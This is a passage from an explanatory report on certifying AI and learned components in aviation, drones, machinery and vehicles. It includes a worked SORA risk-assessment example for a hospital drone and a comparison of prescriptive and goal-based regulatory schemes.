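It should also save people in each domain from inventing their own vocabulary. In its earlier concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to define the parameters of the learned component's operating domain and trace them to the operating domain of the whole system. Those parameters might include visibility, the angle of the sun and worn paint for a camera that helps pilots find the runway, or accents and background noise for software that transcribes radio calls. Engineers following the same instruction would therefore test entirely different conditions for these two systems. Applying the generic text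 to each domain will settle some of the requirements for a particular system, and applicants will have to work out the rest.

The proposal focuses on AI that assists people or works alongside them, so a trained person can still catch some of its mistakes. It is a foundation for certifying autonomous aircraft, but it does not yet provide a way to certify one.

The aviation standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE, in the United States, have been developing a joint standard for machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. It is meant to do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for conventional software, starting with models whose training ends before they enter service. The standard was still a draft when EASA made its proposal. Until authorities accept such a standard as a means of compliance, each applicant has to negotiate more of the method with the authority,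 and different applicants may get different answers.

### A drone, step by step

Drone regulators can use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) to work from a single operation to a list of objectives and how strictly each applies. SORA comes from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. European authorities use it for flights that are too risky for the basic rules but don't call for full certification. The example below is invented and follows version 2.5.

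A hospital wants to fly blood samples to its laboratory by drone. The drone is 1.5 metres across and flies at up to 30 metres per second, below 120 metres and out of its pilot's sight. It flies in uncontrolled airspace over countryside and villages with no more than 200 people per square kilometre.

The operator looks up a ground risk score based on the drone's size, its speed and the population density below. A drone of up to 3 metres and 35 metres per second, flying over fewer than 500 people per square kilometre, scores 5. Each tenfold increase in population density adds a point. The operator can subtract points for safeguards. For example, if the drone has a parachute that makes a crash about ten times less likely to kill someone, and the operator has evidence that it works, the operator can subtract one point, lowering the score from 5 to 4.

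SORA sorts airspace into four classes of air risk, from *a*, where the drone will hardly ever meet another aircraft, to *d*, which includes the controlled airspace around an airport. Low flight over the countryside in uncontrolled airspace falls into class *b*. The operator therefore needs a way to detect other aircraft, but it only has to detect about half of those nearby.

**Combining the two.** A table converts the ground score and the air class into one of six levels, which SORA calls the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level, or SAIL. A ground score of 4 and air class *b* give SAIL III. Small changes to the plan can alter the result:

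| Change to the plan | Ground score | Air class | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | b | III |
| No parachute | 5 | b | IV |
| Route crosses a town with 2,000 people per km² | 5 | c | IV |
| Same town, no parachute | 6 | c | V |
| Route enters controlled airspace around an airport | 4 | d | VI |
| Route stays above land that the operator keeps clear of people | 1 | b | II |

**Objectives.** The SAIL determines how robustly the operator must meet each of 17 safety objectives. *Robustness* combines how much safety a measure provides with how good the proof is, and the weaker of the two counts. At low robustness, the applicant can usually just declare that it has met the objective. Medium robustness requires supporting evidence, and high robustness generally requires a competent third party to check it. These are six of the 17:

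| Objective | SAIL III | SAIL IV |
|---|---|---|
| The operator is competent | Medium | High |
| The design takes account of safety and reliability | Low | Medium |
| Essential parts follow an airworthiness design standard | Not required | Low |
| Operating procedures are defined, validated and followed | High | High |
| The drone protects itself from the pilot's errors | Low | Medium |
| The drone can cope with bad weather | Medium | High |

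The hospital needs an outside check of its procedures but can declare that the design takes account of reliability. In the EU, if the operation moved up to SAIL IV, EASA would also verify the drone's design. SAIL V and VI require a type certificate there, as for a conventional aircraft.

Like the hospital shuttle's radar brake, the parachute saves a lot of testing. JARUS associates SAIL III with losing control no more than about once in 1,000 flight hours, and SAIL IV with once in 10,000. Demonstrating these rates with 95% confidence through flying alone would take about 3,000 hours without losing control at SAIL III and 30,000 at SAIL IV.

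### How far SORA gets

Two inspectors given the same map and drone should arrive at the same SAIL, unless they disagree about the population count. This consistency is an achievement for a goal-based method, and it comes mostly from tables prepared in advance.

SORA grades general objectives very well, but it turns only some of them into specific requirements, so the developer and the authority could still disagree about the objectives. For example, to show at low robustness that the design takes account of safety, the developer must minimise hazards after a probable failure. SORA leaves the developer and the authority to decide which failures are probable and how much minimising is enough.

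SORA also gives less help as the pilot's role shrinks. Several of its 17 objectives concern the remote crew's training, fitness and teamwork, and none is specifically about learned components. If the hospital replaced its pilot with software that chose an emergency landing site from camera images, SORA would still produce a SAIL, but the hospital would need another method to decide how often the software may mistake a playground for an empty field. AMLAS could provide a structure for the safety argument, but the developer would still have to set the acceptable error rate.

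### Machinery: an outside assessor for learned safety functions

Most manufacturers of machines sold in the EU assess their own products. The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applicable from 20 January 2027, removes this option for a short list of products. The list includes vehicle lifts, cartridge-powered nail guns, safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machines with such components built in.

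For these, the manufacturer must involve a *notified body*, one of the private companies that EU governments authorise as inspectors. The notified body can examine a sample of the design, approve and monitor the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check an individual machine. If a machine has a built-in learned system, the notified body assesses only that system. For example, if a warehouse truck uses a trained model to stop for people, a notified body must assess the stopping function, but the manufacturer can assess the forks itself.

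The scope of the rule depends on what "self-evolving" means. The term could cover any component whose behaviour came from training, or only one that continues to learn after sale. Developers of safety functions normally stop the training before sale, so the narrower reading would exclude most trained safety components. According to a UN paper on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems don't learn incrementally on the road, and retraining produces a new version that needs new checks. On the narrower reading, the rule would not cover a similar model in a warehouse truck, even though it seems intended for such models and the model could fail to detect a person just as easily.

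The regulation leaves the technical work to others. For example, it requires that a machine with self-evolving or autonomous behaviour not act beyond its defined task and permitted area of movement. For a tractor, the manufacturer could turn this into a requirement to stay at least one metre inside a mapped boundary and to stop within two seconds if it loses its position. The notified body would then have to decide whether one metre is enough on a wet slope.

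In December 2026 TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, issued a certificate for a self-driving tractor from Oxa, a British developer of autonomous vehicle software. The new regulation applies only weeks later. The value of such a certificate to a buyer depends on which functions the assessor examined, against which standards, and on what kind of site. A tractor that is safe in a fenced yard with trained staff needs a new assessment before it works beside a public footpath.

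### Consistency, cost and who can judge

| Scheme | Who writes most of the specific requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | The manufacturer | An approval authority or its technical service |
| GB 44721-2026 | A standards committee for shared tests, the manufacturer for the rest | Third-party testers and the Chinese industry ministry |
| EASA's AI proposal | The applicant, from EASA's specifications and industry standards | The aviation authority |
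| SORA | The operator and drone maker, from graded objectives | The national authority, and EASA for riskier designs |
| EU Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer, using standards where they exist | A notified body, for the listed learned functions |

Fixed tests are the most consistent. If the test is whether a car avoids a collision when another vehicle cuts in with 1.64 seconds to spare, a laboratory in Spain should get the same result as one in Sweden. Consistency matters especially for Regulation 185, because a country that recognises another's approval accepts that country's judgement of the safety case. Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements also apply to authorities in the countries receiving an approval. The United Kingdom answered that they apply only to the authority granting it. A weak authority's approval could therefore allow cars onto the roads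 of countries whose own experts would have rejected the safety case.

Prescriptive rules are usually cheaper for developers too, because a regulator works out a number once and each company pays only to test against it. Under a goal-based rule, each company also pays to derive its own number, and each authority pays to review it. Even SMIRK, with one pedestrian on an empty simulated road, needed a large safety case. This cost falls hardest on small companies, though SESEC expects China's standard to also raise the cost of entry for companies that are unprepared.

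The United Kingdom has raised the idea of approving the driving system separately from the vehicle, so that a supplier could go through much of the assessment once and sell to several carmakers. Its paper lists three difficulties: some requirements are hard to split between the two companies, a supplier might withhold information, and it could be unclear who was legally responsible. One company would supply the brakes and another the software that uses them, as when Uber fitted its system to a Volvo.

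Goal-based rules adapt better to new technology. Some developers now use a single AI model for the entire driving task, from camera images to steering. A rule that sets an error rate for the pedestrian detector cannot apply to a system without a separate detector. The developer can still make a safety case, at least in form, by arguing from the behaviour of the whole vehicle. Japan has nevertheless asked the UN group to consider whether these systems need specific requirements, because it is hard to see how they reach a decision, to reproduce that decision or to find the cause of an accident.

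Changing the rules is slow. In November 2026, seven parties to the UN agreements, including China, the EU and the United States, proposed to prepare at least two rounds of amendments, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. The last drafts would be due by January 2029. By contrast, Waymo updated its whole fleet within two weeks to stop the school-bus violations, but it judged for itself whether the fix was good enough.

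A sensible division would depend on how well people understand each situation. Cut-ins, stopped school buses and police hand signals recur in every city, and a regulator can describe them well enough to prescribe a test. Letting each company decide what stopping for a school bus means has little benefit. For rarer situations, or behaviour that depends on the design, the developer knows more than any committee and should write the requirement, provided someone capable reviews it. When an incident reveals a situation that every developer ought to handle, the regulator can prescribe a test for it.

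The review is the weak point. An assessor can test a light or a brake with an instrument and a procedure, but assessing a learned component means judging whether the data are sufficient, whether errors in successive images are independent, and which hazards the developer has overlooked. Barker and colleagues could draw on published guidance for their AI-controlled ship, but it contained no pass mark.

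Few assessors are likely to have had much practice. In a 2025 survey of 41 developers of autonomous systems, 24% of the systems were certified, or about ten systems if each developer described one. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the true share could be between about 14% and 39%, and developers who answer surveys about certification may be unusually interested in it. The other 76% combines systems that failed certification, systems whose developers never applied, and systems that no law required anyone to certify. The survey suggests that experience is scarce, but it is weak evidence of how hard certification is.

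Regulators have begun to pool what experience there is. In October 2026 the UN working party held the first meeting of a workshop on putting Regulation 185 into practice, where authorities, inspectors and manufacturers can compare interpretations and propose amendments. The TÜV Association, which represents inspection companies, and the international carmakers' association jointly serve as its secretary. Both know the subject as well as anyone, but they also represent companies with a stake in the assessments, since inspection companies will earn fees from them and carmakers will be trying to pass them.
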